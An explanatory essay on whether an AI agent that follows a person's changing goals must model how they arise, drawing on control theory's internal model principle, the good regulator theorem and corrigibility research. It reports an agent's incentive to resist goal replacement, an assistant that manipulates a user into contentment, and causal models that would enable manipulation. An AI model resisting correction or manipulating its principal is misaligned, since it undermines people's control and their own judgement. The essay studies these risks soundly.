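# Must an agent that follows a person's changing goals contain a model of how those goals arise?

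## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Some agents now work for the same person for weeks or months, during which the person's goals change. The question is whether an agent can keep up reliably without containing a model of how those goals arise. It has roots in control theory, the mathematics of devices that hold a quantity at a desired value, and in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Control theorists proved their results about signals fed to machines. *Internal models in control, biology and neuroscience* (Huang, Isidori and colleagues, 2019) extended the discussion to living things, but applying these ideas to a person's goals is a further inference that needs its own defence.

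Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to find her a flat, and the search takes six weeks. At first she wants the lowest rent. In the third week she accepts a job across town and starts to care about the commute. In the fifth her mother falls ill and she wants a spare room. One kind of assistant changes the search only when she tells it what she now wants. Another kind reads the job offer in her email and moves the search across town the same evening, then starts collecting two-bedroom flats when a hospital appointment appears in her calendar. If it guesses right, she gains a few days, but if her brother were going to take their mother in, the assistant would have spent those days on a goal she never had.

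Companies now sell agents that could work either way. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. OpenAI launched always-on agents called dots in September 2026. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, an essay on a software vendor's blog, quotes the company's promise of finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask". In one case Reynar relays, a dot noticed that its user had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice without being asked, and sent it only after he approved. There is less research on changing goals than these products might suggest. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a person's higher-level goals can change considerably over months, and most modelling techniques for language models don't account for this.

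### Principals, instructions and correction

The woman is the assistant's *principal*, the person or group whose goals the agent should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, uses the word for everyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These include the businesses that build on Claude and the people who talk to it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) applies the word to the developer who sets an agent's goal. Most agents have several principals, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that their interests may conflict. Following a single principal whose goals change is easier, though still hard.

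*Instruction following* means doing what the principal has said to do, and changing course once the principal says something else. This definition doesn't settle what counts as the instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) asks models to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions, to rank them by the authority of their source, and to use defaults where nobody has specified anything. Askell and colleagues separate a principal's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. An agent can therefore track a person's words or the wants behind them, which differ in the third week of the flat search.

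*Corrigibility* is an agent's disposition to accept correction, changed goals and shutdown from its principal without resistance or manipulation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014) announced the paper that introduced the notion. That paper defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates when its makers step in to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. An agent is less likely to achieve a goal if that goal is replaced, so almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent the replacement. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that, besides accepting shutdown, the original definition covers not deceiving people and keeping safety measures in repair.

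Hudson gives three reasons for changing an agent's goal. The developer may have specified it badly, the agent may have learned it badly, or people may now want a different goal. Better engineering could in principle remove the first two, but the third would remain even with a flawless agent. Under Hudson's formal test, a goal is corrigible if the best actions would always be the same even if the goal were guaranteed to survive every update sent through the proper channels. An agent with such a goal would have no reason to act differently if it learned that all future corrections would fail.

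Corrigibility requires more than obedience. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". An assistant could follow every instruction the woman gave and still fail that condition if it talked her into wanting the flats it had already found. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which carries out anybody's orders, including malicious ones.

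An agent that can predict a person's changes of mind still has to accept correction. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* considers an AI that works out all the updates its programmers' reactions would imply and then ignores the programmers. They still need to be able to watch and correct the actual system, because its calculation may be wrong. Similarly, the assistant that moves the search early has to accept her change of mind when she announces it, even if it did not predict that change.

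### The control loop

Control theory has terms for this kind of situation. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, divides the world into three parts. The *exosystem* is the outside process that generates the signal to be tracked. The *controller* is the device that acts, and the *plant* is the part of the world it acts on. The *tracking error* is the difference between the signal and what the plant is doing.

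A household thermostat has all of these. Suppose the owner turns the dial to 21 degrees while the room is at 18. The thermostat compares the two temperatures and switches the heater on because the room is three degrees too cold. When the room reaches 21 degrees, it switches the heater off. Engineers call this error feedback because the gap between the two temperatures, the error, drives the correction.

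| Term | Heated room | Flat search |
|---|---|---|
| Exosystem | The owner, in so far as she sets the dial | Whatever produces the woman's goals: job, family, mood |
| Signal | The dial setting | What she wants from the search now |
| Controller | The thermostat | The AI assistant |
| Plant | The heater and the room | Listings, letting agents' inboxes, her calendar |
| Tracking error | Degrees between dial and room | The gap between what she wants now and what the assistant is bringing about |

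The thermostat follows its owner's setting and contains no information about the owner. It works equally well whether she felt cold, expects guests, or bumped the dial by accident. Anyone who claims that following a person's goals requires a model of the person has to explain how the flat search differs from heating a room.

An agent's error can be measured against at least two targets, the person's last instruction and her current goal. A thermostat's dial shows the target in the same units as the thermometer, so subtracting one from the other gives the error. People have no such dial. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) recasts alignment as a control problem over changing preferences, and treats those preferences as a hidden quantity that a system must infer from behaviour, feedback and language. In the third week, the waiting assistant has no tracking error measured against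 her last instruction, but its error measured against her current goal grows until she speaks.

The other difference is that an assistant usually influences the goals it follows. Wonham compares the exosystem to an orchestra, and the controller and plant to an attentive but passive audience. But if an assistant shows the woman fifteen flats with gardens, she may end up wanting a garden. In Kanwal and Tran's equations, a person's next preferences depend partly on what the AI has just done.

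### Three kinds of model

"Model of the principal" can mean anything from a line in a notebook to a theory of someone's character. Notation from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, helps to separate the possibilities, although the division into three kinds is not theirs. They write $s_t$ for the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t$ for the AI's action, and $\theta_t$ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges events. A single rule then generates the next state of both the world and the person:

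$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

A *record of the current goal* is the weakest kind of model. The agent stores what the principal wants now, which is an estimate of the relevant part of $\theta_t$, and overwrites it when told to. For the flat search, this could be a short file listing a rent ceiling, a maximum commute and one spare room. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) surveys systems of this sort, which update facts about a user from one conversation to the next. A thermostat needs even less, since the position of its dial records the target temperature.

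An agent with a *predictive model of goal change* can also forecast $\theta_{t+1}$. Kanwal and Tran describe a regularity that would support such forecasts. People often plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then switch to the immediate one as the moment of choice approaches. An agent could learn the timing of these reversals from dates and choices alone, with no account of why they happen. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that does something between recording and forecasting. It remembers which questions the user has answered and asks again only on evidence that the preference has changed, so it would need some idea of what such evidence looks like.

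The strongest kind is a *causal model of the principal*, which represents why goals change, including how the agent's own actions would change them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat properly. So it soothes her, and she keeps eating badly but ends up content. An agent with an explicit causal model could predict this and use the prediction either to avoid influencing her or to influence her deliberately.

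Prediction and causal understanding are easy to confuse because they give the same forecasts as long as the agent behaves as it has before. Suppose an assistant has always sent three listings a day and has learned how the woman's wishes drift under that treatment. If it starts sending thirty, she may tire of the search and take the next flat she sees, and the assistant may have learned nothing that would predict this. A causal model would also distinguish changes that look the same from outside. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates preferences that shift because a person has learned something from changes in what the person values. The woman may drop a neighbourhood because she hears that it floods, or because she now cares more about living near her mother than near the river. An agent could foresee the first change from the flood report, but to foresee the second it would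 need to represent something about her.

Whether an agent must model how goals are generated may therefore depend on the kind of model. One can accept that every useful assistant keeps a record, doubt that it needs forecasts, and deny that it needs a causal model. The answer for the causal model matters most for corrigibility, because an agent would need that kind of model to plan how to manipulate its principal.

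### Three meanings of "robust"

Reliable following has to survive things going wrong, and "robust" covers at least three sorts of trouble.

In control theory the word usually concerns errors in the machinery or the world. Wonham uses it for tracking that stays perfect when the system's parameters vary within reasonable limits. For example, if somebody opens a window, the room loses heat faster than the designer assumed, and the thermostat runs the heater for longer. For the assistant, the equivalent is a listings site that changes its forms or a message that never arrives.

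Robustness to new kinds of goal is a different property. If the owner decides that she wants drier air, no position of the dial expresses that. The woman might decide in week six to stay where she is and renegotiate her lease, and no setting of rent, commute and rooms expresses that either. Wonham's theorem does little to establish this kind of robustness. He lets the exosystem vary, but a small disturbance only shifts it onto a neighbouring path under the same dynamics.

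A goal of a familiar kind can also change at an unforeseen time. Kanwal and Tran note that formal models of preference include both gradual drift and abrupt switches between regimes, and a switch can happen when the assistant is halfway through paying a deposit. Hudson describes a stricter property, related to corrigibility, that covers such cases. A goal is interruptible if the chance of an update interrupting an action never changes which actions are best. The thermostat handles timing fairly well, since its owner can turn the dial at any hour and the room will follow after a lag. It also compensates for open windows. But it can't respond to a request for drier air, so an argument based on the thermostat's success supports robustness to unforeseen timing and to disturbances, but not to new kinds of goals.

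### Five views

The oldest of the five main positions comes from control theory. Its internal model principle holds that a controller can track a signal exactly and robustly only if it contains a copy of the dynamics generating that signal. For an agent following a person's goals, this would mean a copy of whatever produces the goals. A second position is that an agent that performs well across enough different tasks and goals must have acquired a model of what it is dealing with, even if its designers did not intend it to. A third, which takes the thermostat as its example, is that an agent can follow any sequence of goals by reading the current instruction each time it acts, without representing where the goals come from. A fourth is that instructions contain too little information for this to work. Russell takes this view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and proposes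 machines that begin uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. The fifth is that "contains a model" is too weak a claim to settle anything. *The internal model principle*, an explanatory essay on the theorem, illustrates this worry by noting that if all the states of any controller are lumped into one, and all the states of any environment are too, the two match trivially.

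## The view that exact tracking requires a copy of the process that sets the goals

The oldest of these views began with a practical problem in feedback. By the 1930s, research at Bell Telephone Laboratories had given engineers a sound theory of linear feedback, and Wonham draws two lessons from it. First, a controller that reacts only to its error can make that error small only by reacting very strongly. Second, if the controller also contains a generator for the kind of signal it has to follow, the final error falls to exactly zero with only moderate reactions, even when the machinery differs somewhat from its specification. A familiar generator is the integrator, which keeps a running total of past errors and can therefore hold a steady output after the error has gone.

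In the 1970s control theorists asked whether this useful design was also necessary. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that it is for linear systems. In these systems, any controller that keeps regulating properly when the system's parameters shift slightly must use feedback of the quantity it regulates and must have, inside the feedback loop, a "suitably reduplicated model" of the dynamics that generate the signals. This requirement is called the internal model principle.

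Davison supplied the other half, a method for building such a controller. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, describe it as combining a copy of the exosystem, driven by the error, with a second component that keeps the whole loop stable. Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, then proved a version for abstract automata that needs no linear algebra. Bin and colleagues now regard the principle as a general pattern for many theorems rather than a single theorem.

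### A worked example

Take an agent with a single number to adjust, its output $y$, and a principal whose goal at step $t$ is another number, $r(t)$. At each step the agent sees the tracking error $e(t) = r(t) - y(t)$ and moves its output by half of that:

$$y(t+1) = y(t) + k\,e(t), \qquad k = 0.5$$

The agent has to move before it sees the next goal. (If it heard the next goal in time it could go straight there, and the view that reading instructions is enough starts from that possibility.)

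Suppose the goal stays at 8, the output starts at 0, and the agent halves the error at each step. The error runs 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on towards zero, so the agent needs nothing more than this correction to follow a person whose goal never changes.

When the goal rises by $d = 1$ at every step, each step removes half of the error and adds 1, so $e(t+1) = 0.5\,e(t) + 1$, and the error settles at 2. The agent sees and corrects for this gap at every step, but the gap never closes because the agent has to move by 1 each time to keep up, and it moves that far only when the error is 2. In general, the error settles at $d/k$.

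Reacting more strongly helps a little. With $k = 1$, the permanent error falls to 1. But if $k$ reaches 2, each correction overshoots by at least as much as the error it was correcting, so the loop never settles. No choice of $k$ reduces the permanent error to $d/2$, let alone zero.

What works is a second state, $v$, that learns the drift:

$$y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.5\,e(t) + v(t), \qquad v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.1\,e(t)$$

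While the agent is behind, $v$ grows. If the agent starts level with the goal, it falls furthest behind at the third step, by 1.65, and is within a quarter of a unit by the tenth. Eventually $v$ settles at 1 and the error at 0, so the agent keeps moving by 1 at every step even though there is no error to correct.

The simple agent has more trouble with a goal that alternates between $+1$ on even steps and $-1$ on odd ones, as when an owner wants the room a degree warmer than usual by day and a degree cooler by night. Because the agent always heads for the previous goal, its output settles into having the wrong sign, at $-1/3$ when the goal is $+1$ and $+1/3$ when the goal is $-1$. This leaves an error of size 4/3, compared with 1 for an agent that did nothing.

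Here the cure is a state that flips its sign at each step, with the error adjusting its size:

$$y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.5\,e(t) + f(t), \qquad f(t+1) = -f(t) + 0.5\,e(t)$$

After an initial setback, the error halves at each step. The state $f$ ends up alternating between $+2$ and $-2$, the amounts by which the goal jumps.

| Permanent size of the error | Simple agent | With drift state $v$ | With flipping state $f$ |
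|---|---|---|---|
| Constant goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal drifting by 1 per step | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Goal alternating between +1 and −1 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0 |

An extra state removes the error only if it can produce the same kind of movement as the goal. The drift state is almost useless for following an alternating goal, although it adds as much memory as the flipping state. An agent with both states would follow all three goals, and any sum of them, with no permanent error.

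So far the actuator, the part that carries out the agent's moves, has worked perfectly. If it delivers only 90% of each move, the drift-learning agent still reaches zero error on the drifting goal. Its $v$ settles at 1.11 instead of 1, because 90% of 1.11 is about 1. The agent was not told about the fault and has no separate record of it.

Unlike the simple agent, which had feedback but failed for lack of a model, an agent that outputs the stated goal directly fails because it doesn't check the result. If a fault cuts its output by 10% and the goal is 50, it orders 50 and gets 45. It stays 10% off for as long as the fault lasts, however accurately it receives the goal, and the shortfall grows if the goal drifts upwards.

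Containing the right state isn't enough either. If the agent adds more than half of each error to $v$, instead of a tenth, it overreacts to its own corrections and the swings grow without limit. Żak's engineering handout *The internal model principle* gives a similar example in continuous time. One integrator leaves a permanent error of 2 on a steadily rising signal. Two integrators in series contain the required copy, but with the plant in this example they make the loop unstable and the error diverges.

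### The linear theorem

The general result replaces "constant", "drifting" and "alternating" with the *modes* of the exosystem. A mode is one of the basic motions from which a linear system builds everything it does, such as holding still, drifting steadily or oscillating at a fixed frequency. Paunonen (2015), in *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems*, states the theorem for a broad class of plants that includes heat spreading through a solid. In slightly simplified notation, the exosystem and the controller are

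$$\dot q = S q, \qquad\qquad \dot z = G_1 z + G_2 e, \quad u = K z$$

Here $q$ is the state of the exosystem, $z$ the state of the controller, $e$ the error and $u$ the command sent to the plant. The matrix $S$ determines the modes of the goal signal, and $G_1$ determines the motions the controller can produce without input.

A controller regulates robustly if the error still decays to zero exponentially after any small change to the plant that leaves the loop stable. When the closed loop is stable and the agent tracks $p$ quantities, the controller regulates robustly if and only if $G_1$ contains at least $p$ independent copies of every mode of $S$. This means that each eigenvalue of $S$ must appear in $G_1$ with at least $p$ independent Jordan chains, each at least as long as the one in $S$. Steady drift corresponds to the eigenvalue 0 with a chain of length two.

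The equations show why a copy is necessary. When the error is zero, the term $G_2 e$ vanishes and the controller receives no input. But the goal is still moving, so the plant needs a changing command to stay on it. That command can only come from the controller's own dynamics, $\dot z = G_1 z$, which must therefore include the goal's modes.

The theorem requires one copy per tracked quantity because faults can affect each quantity differently. Suppose the assistant follows both the woman's rent ceiling and her maximum commute, and both rise by 1 a week. One drift state could serve both if there were no faults. But if 90% of the rent adjustments and only 80% of the commute adjustments take effect, rent needs a drift state of 1.11 and commute needs 1.25, so one state can't serve both. The agent also needs at least as many independent commands as quantities to track, so an assistant that could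 change only the rent filter would fail to track both, regardless of what it contained.

Paunonen notes an exception: a smaller model may be enough if the designer knows in advance which faults can occur. Laakkonen (2022), in *A fractional representation approach to the robust regulation problem*, also narrows the requirement. The controller needs a copy of only the signal's *unstable* dynamics, the parts that don't die out on their own. If the woman's craving for a roof terrace halves every day, the assistant's error from ignoring it also shrinks toward zero.

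The copy can sometimes be outside the controller. Żak's version of the theorem requires only that the controller and plant together contain the model. In the worked example, the output kept its value between moves, so the plant already contained a model of a constant goal. If the output instead leaked away by 10% at each step, the simple agent would settle one-sixth short of a constant goal, while a controller with its own integrator would still reach it. Relying on the plant for the copy is therefore safe only while the plant behaves as expected.

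For nonlinear systems, the requirement changes slightly. Bin and colleagues show that the controller must be able to generate the *command* that holds the error at zero. That command depends on the plant as well as the goal, and the controller may be able to generate it with far fewer variables than the exosystem has. They trace the general nonlinear theory to work by Isidori and Byrnes in 1990. Early controllers of this type could not handle uncertainty about the exosystem itself, and researchers developed adaptive methods to address this from the mid-1990s.

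### The abstract theorem and its proof

Wonham's abstract version removes equations, numbers and linearity. Let $X$ be the set of all joint states of the exosystem, controller and plant. A function $\alpha$ maps each joint state to the next one, and a function $\gamma$ maps each joint state to the controller's part of it. Let $K$ be the set of good states, those with zero tracking error.

Wonham assumes that, wherever the system starts, it enters a set $A$ of settled states after finitely many steps and never leaves. There is exactly one settled state for each state of the exosystem, and the settled states follow one another just as the exosystem's states do. The theorem then needs three conditions:

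1. *Staying in good states.* Every settled state is good: $A \subseteq K$.
2. *A controller that runs on its own while there.* If two good states $x$ and $x'$ have the same controller part, so do their successors: $\gamma(x) = \gamma(x')$ implies $\gamma(\alpha(x)) = \gamma(\alpha(x'))$.
3. *Detectability.* If $x$ and $x'$ are different settled states, the controller's part eventually differs: $\gamma(\alpha^n(x)) \neq \gamma(\alpha^n(x'))$ for some $n \geq 0$.

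The conclusion is that some rule $\alpha_C$, acting on the controller's states alone, satisfies $\alpha_C(\gamma(x)) = \gamma(\alpha(x))$ for every good state $x$, and that no two settled states share a controller state.

*Proof.* Take any controller state $c$ that occurs among the good states, pick a good state $x$ with $\gamma(x) = c$, and define $\alpha_C(c) = \gamma(\alpha(x))$. By condition 2 the choice of $x$ makes no difference, so the rule is well defined, and it is the only one that fits. For the other part, suppose two different settled states had the same controller state. By condition 2 their successors would also share a controller state. Those successors are settled too, and therefore good by condition 1, so the argument applies again at the next step and at every step after it. The two controller histories would then be identical for ever, which contradicts condition 3. $\blacksquare$

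Together, the two parts mean that each state of the exosystem has its own matching state in the controller, and that under the controller's rule these matching states follow one another exactly as the exosystem's states do. Someone who could see only the controller could therefore identify the exosystem's current state and work out all the later ones.

Condition 2, under which the controller ignores the outside world, describes error feedback when the error is zero. A controller driven only by its error then receives no outside input, so its next state can depend only on its current state.

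Wonham also shows that robustness can replace this assumption. Suppose perfect regulation holds under a set of disturbances rich enough to move the exosystem's and plant's parts of the joint state through all their possible values while the controller's part stays the same. The regulation equation gives the same next controller state in every case, so that next state can depend only on the controller's present state. This is condition 2, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. This second version is more interesting for AI agents because it starts from robust good performance and doesn't assume that the agent was built around an error signal.

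### A chase on a ring

A small chase meets all three conditions. Put a target and an agent on a ring of twelve squares, numbered 0 to 11. The target moves one square clockwise at each step. While the two are on different squares the agent stays where it is, and once they share a square it moves one square clockwise at each step. If the target is on square $i$ and the agent on square $j$, the joint state changes by this rule, counting round the ring:

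$$\alpha(i, j) = \begin{cases} (i+1,\; j+1) & \text{if } i = j \\ (i+1,\; j) & \text{if } i \neq j \end{cases}$$

The good states are the twelve in which the agent and the target are on the same square. The target reaches the waiting agent within eleven steps, and they stay together from then on. While they are together, the agent's next square depends only on its present one, and the agent is on a different square in each of the twelve good states. So the conditions hold, and the rule they guarantee is $\alpha_C(j) = j + 1$, which is the target's own rule. Once the two have met, the agent would stay on the target even if it could no longer see it.

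An agent that always steps to the square where it last saw the target does worse. It records the target's position accurately, but the target has moved on by the time it arrives, so it stays one square behind forever, just as the simple agent stayed 2 behind a drifting goal.

Suppose the target is also either red or blue, and that the agent's movements never depend on the colour. Two joint states that differ only in colour produce the same sequence of agent positions, so detectability fails. To fix this, Wonham replaces the exosystem with its "observable factor", which here means treating red and blue as one state. The theorem then requires the agent to copy the target's movement but not its colour.

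### The case for applying the theorem to a principal

None of these proofs is about people. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) treats the training of a neural network as a control design problem, and Kanwal and Tran have written control equations for changing preferences. But no published theorem seems to have a human principal as the exosystem, so extending the results from machines to people is an inference.

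This inference is better than it may look, because the abstract theorem doesn't assume that goals are numbers, that people are linear systems, or that the controller is a thermostat. Its goals can be any states, and a neural network with a file of notes counts as a controller just as a circuit does. Someone who rejects the inference has to deny one of the three conditions or the existence of the settled states.

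In the flat search, suppose the woman's rent ceiling rises by £10 a week as she tires of looking, and viewings take a week to arrange. An assistant that corrects half of the gap each week will show her flats £20 below what she would now pay for as long as the drift lasts. If an assistant shows no such lag, something in the loop must be supplying the £10. It might be a pattern of activations in a neural network or a line in a notes file ("raise by £10 each Monday"). To stay on target even when one viewing in ten falls through, the assistant must also adjust the size of its moves according to the results, because a schedule fixed in advance can't account for the missed viewings.

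Biologists and neuroscientists already apply the principle to systems that nobody designed. Bin and colleagues explain that these researchers work in the opposite direction from engineers, starting with an organism that regulates something well and using the theorem to decide what to look for inside it. The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, for example, swims towards food successfully only because it can adapt to sudden changes in the concentration of an attractant. If a cell's adaptation is exact and survives variation in its parts, a biologist can use the theorem as a reason to look for an integrator in the cell's chemistry. A researcher could reason the same way about an assistant whose training included no instruction to model its user.

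There is also some evidence that goals change in patterns an agent could copy. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found groups of participants whose moral choices shifted gradually, a kind of drift in which they relied on fewer features of each case in later sessions. Carroll and colleagues point out that existing alignment techniques represent a person's preferences with one static reward function. By analogy with the worked example, this is a model of a constant goal, and an agent with no other model would lag behind a principal whose goals drift.

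*Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that alignment requires understanding the mechanisms by which preferences change. This sounds like the control theorists' conclusion, but the paper's argument is about which preferences deserve to be followed. Someone who starts using fewer features may have learned what matters to them, or may have stopped thinking about all the information, and a developer may want the AI to follow the change only in the first case. An agent could track both people exactly, with the same drift state, without distinguishing between the two cases.

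The weakest part of the inference is the requirement of exact tracking, because the theorem doesn't cover agents that merely stay close to the goal. If the woman's ceiling rose by 10 pence a week, the simple assistant would lag by 20 pence, and she would never notice. In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) consider the demand for an exact internal generator unrealistic even for continuous physical signals, and propose regulating only discrete events instead. An agent following a person's goals might similarly aim to get the important switches right, such as the week she takes the new job, and tolerate small errors between them. It is a separate question whether people's goals come close enough to the theorem's conditions for it to apply.

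### A copy of the pattern

If all the conditions held for some principal, the agent would need more than a record of the current goal, though possibly not much more.

For example, a nurse might work two days on and one day off. She wants her flat at 18 degrees on working days and 21 on days off, so her goals repeat in the order 18, 18, 21. Because the rooms warm up slowly, the heating has to start the day before a day off. A controller that stores only the current goal has two possible states, and when the stored goal is 18 it cannot determine whether to start heating that night. The theorem requires at least three states, one for each day of the rota, so the controller has to be in different states on the two working days even though the nurse wants the same temperature on both.

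The theorem's one-to-one matching implies that if two conditions of a principal produce the same goal today but will call for different actions next month, a perfectly tracking agent must already distinguish them. It can't wait for the change to show up as an error, because an agent that tracks perfectly never makes one. So where the theorem applies, perfect tracking requires a predictive model of goal change.

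But the nurse's thermostat needs only three states in a cycle. It contains nothing about nursing, tiredness or why she likes a warm room when she is at home. A father whose daughter stays with him every third day could have exactly the same pattern of goals, and the same thermostat would serve him. In the worked example, $v$ settled at 1 because the goal rose by 1 per step, and $v$ would have settled there whether the goal rose because of a pay rise or despair.

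Wonham quotes Mark Twain's account of learning to pilot a Mississippi steamboat, in which an older pilot tells him to steer by "the shape that's in your head". A pilot can know every bend of a river this way without knowing what made it bend. A *model* in this sense also differs from a set of beliefs about the person. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) calls the principle's models and those of Bayesian statistics "quite different things", though it goes on to connect them. Some critics think the control theorists' sense of the word is too minimal to matter.

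The copy includes a person's psychology to the extent that it affects the sequence of goals. If a woman wants a spare room whenever her mother is ill, an agent that tracks her goals perfectly needs some state that varies with her mother's health. The agent doesn't have to represent the illness as an illness, or the wish as a daughter's wish.

The theorem does not require a causal model of the principal, because in Wonham's set-up the exosystem follows its own rule whatever the controller does. The rule that the controller copies therefore can't include the effects of the agent's own acts on the principal.

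## The view that broad competence requires a model

The internal model principle covers agents that follow one signal perfectly. Another argument that models are necessary is about agents that do many different things fairly well. It uses *selection theorems*, which let us infer a system's internal structure from its good performance, regardless of who built it or how they trained it. Most of these theorems concern a model of the agent's surroundings, and extending them to a model of the person giving the instructions requires further assumptions.

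### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) made an early attempt to prove that modelling a system is a necessary part of regulating it. Their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In their set-up, a system is in some state $s$, a regulator takes an action $r$, and the two together determine an outcome $z$. The regulator succeeds when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure this variation by entropy, $H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$, which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

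They had in mind regulators that respond to the causes of trouble before any error appears. A cow's brain has a centre that generates heat once its blood has cooled, but its skin senses cold air first, so the cow can respond before its blood cools. The flat-hunting assistant works the same way when it acts on the job offer in the woman's email.

The theorem is that the simplest regulator that minimizes the entropy of outcomes chooses its action as a function of the system's state, $r = h(s)$. Suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes takes an action leading to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes an action leading to $z_2$. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy, so this regulator can't be optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator takes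 only one action in each state.

Conant and Ashby call $h$ a model because it maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. But $h$ can be constant, giving the same action in every state. Suppose the woman wants low rent on some days, a short commute on others and a spare room on the rest, and the assistant has found one flat with all three. Sending her that flat every day always produces the same outcome, a contented client, so the assistant is an optimal regulator even though its actions don't depend on what she wants that day. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and add that a deterministic rule for acting is no real evidence of a model.

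Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since an assistant that never sends her anything produces a perfectly regular outcome. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* counts more than 1,700 citations of the 1970 paper and notes that people still dispute whether it proves the claim in its title. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to regulators with imperfect knowledge of their environment, but keeps low entropy as the aim. There are also apparent counterexamples. According to Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, researchers in artificial life have produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

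### Storing information before the task arrives

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, repairs the argument by changing the order in which the agent receives information. The agent first sees data $X$ that bear on the state of a system $S$, and can keep only a memory $M$ of them. A second input, $Y$, then specifies its task, and it must act on $M$ and $Y$ alone. Wentworth also replaces low entropy with high expected utility as the measure of success, so doing nothing no longer succeeds merely because it is predictable.

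Suppose the possible tasks are so varied that whenever two data sets imply different probability distributions $P(S \mid X)$, the best action differs in at least one task. An agent that always acts optimally must then store everything in $X$ that bears on $S$, namely $P(S \mid X)$. If it stored the same memory for two such data sets, it would act identically in both cases on a task where the best actions differ, and so do worse than it could have in at least one case.

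For example, the assistant might read the woman's inbox for a month, then lose access and have to rely on its notes. If it knew that she would only ask whether to book viewings on Saturdays or Sundays, a one-word note would be enough. If she might ask about rent, commuting, pets or the length of the lease, it would have to note whatever the inbox revealed about each. A constant policy no longer works because the assistant doesn't know in advance which policy it will need.

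This argument depends on the agent having limited memory. An assistant that archived the whole inbox would satisfy the conclusion without working anything out, because the archive would contain everything the inbox revealed about the person. Only an agent that stores no more than it needs must reduce the data to the distribution itself. A neural network is closer to this case than the archiving assistant is. As a commenter on Wentworth's post points out, training extracts information from a dataset into the network's weights, and the network must later handle new inputs without access to the dataset.

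### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues treat the agent as a *goal-conditioned policy*, a rule that chooses the next action from the goal and the history so far, so they need no separate memory stage. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. They define a world model as any approximation to these probabilities with a limit on its error.

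They assume that the probabilities never change, that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and that it sees the current state in full. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions and never chooses at random.

The simplest goals are to reach certain states now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues join these into sequences, and call the number of steps in a sequence its *depth*. They also use either-or goals, which the agent achieves by completing any one of several sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each is to work, so a competent robot's choice gives some information about those probabilities.

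For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. $\delta$ is the agent's *regret*, the fraction by which it may fall short. With $\delta = 0.04$, an agent must succeed at least 48% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 50% of the time.

To see how choices reveal probabilities, suppose an outsider wants to know what the assistant has learned about a letting agency. The agency answers 30% of early-morning enquiries on the same day. The outsider can't look inside the assistant but can set it goals, and proceeds as follows:

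1. Choose a number of attempts, $N$, and a threshold, $k$.
2. Give the assistant an either-or goal. It can open the calendar first and then get same-day answers to at most $k$ of its next $N$ early enquiries, or open the inbox first and then get same-day answers to more than $k$ of them.
3. Note which one it opens.
4. Repeat with higher values of $k$ until the assistant switches from the inbox to the calendar. If it switches at $k^*$, estimate the probability as $(k^* - \tfrac{1}{2})/N$.

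With ten attempts, the chance of at most two answers is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect assistant therefore opens the inbox when $k = 2$ and the calendar when $k = 3$, which gives an estimate of 0.25. With a hundred attempts, it switches at $k = 30$, and the estimate is 0.295. The outsider needs to see only the assistant's first action each time and doesn't have to see any enquiries being sent.

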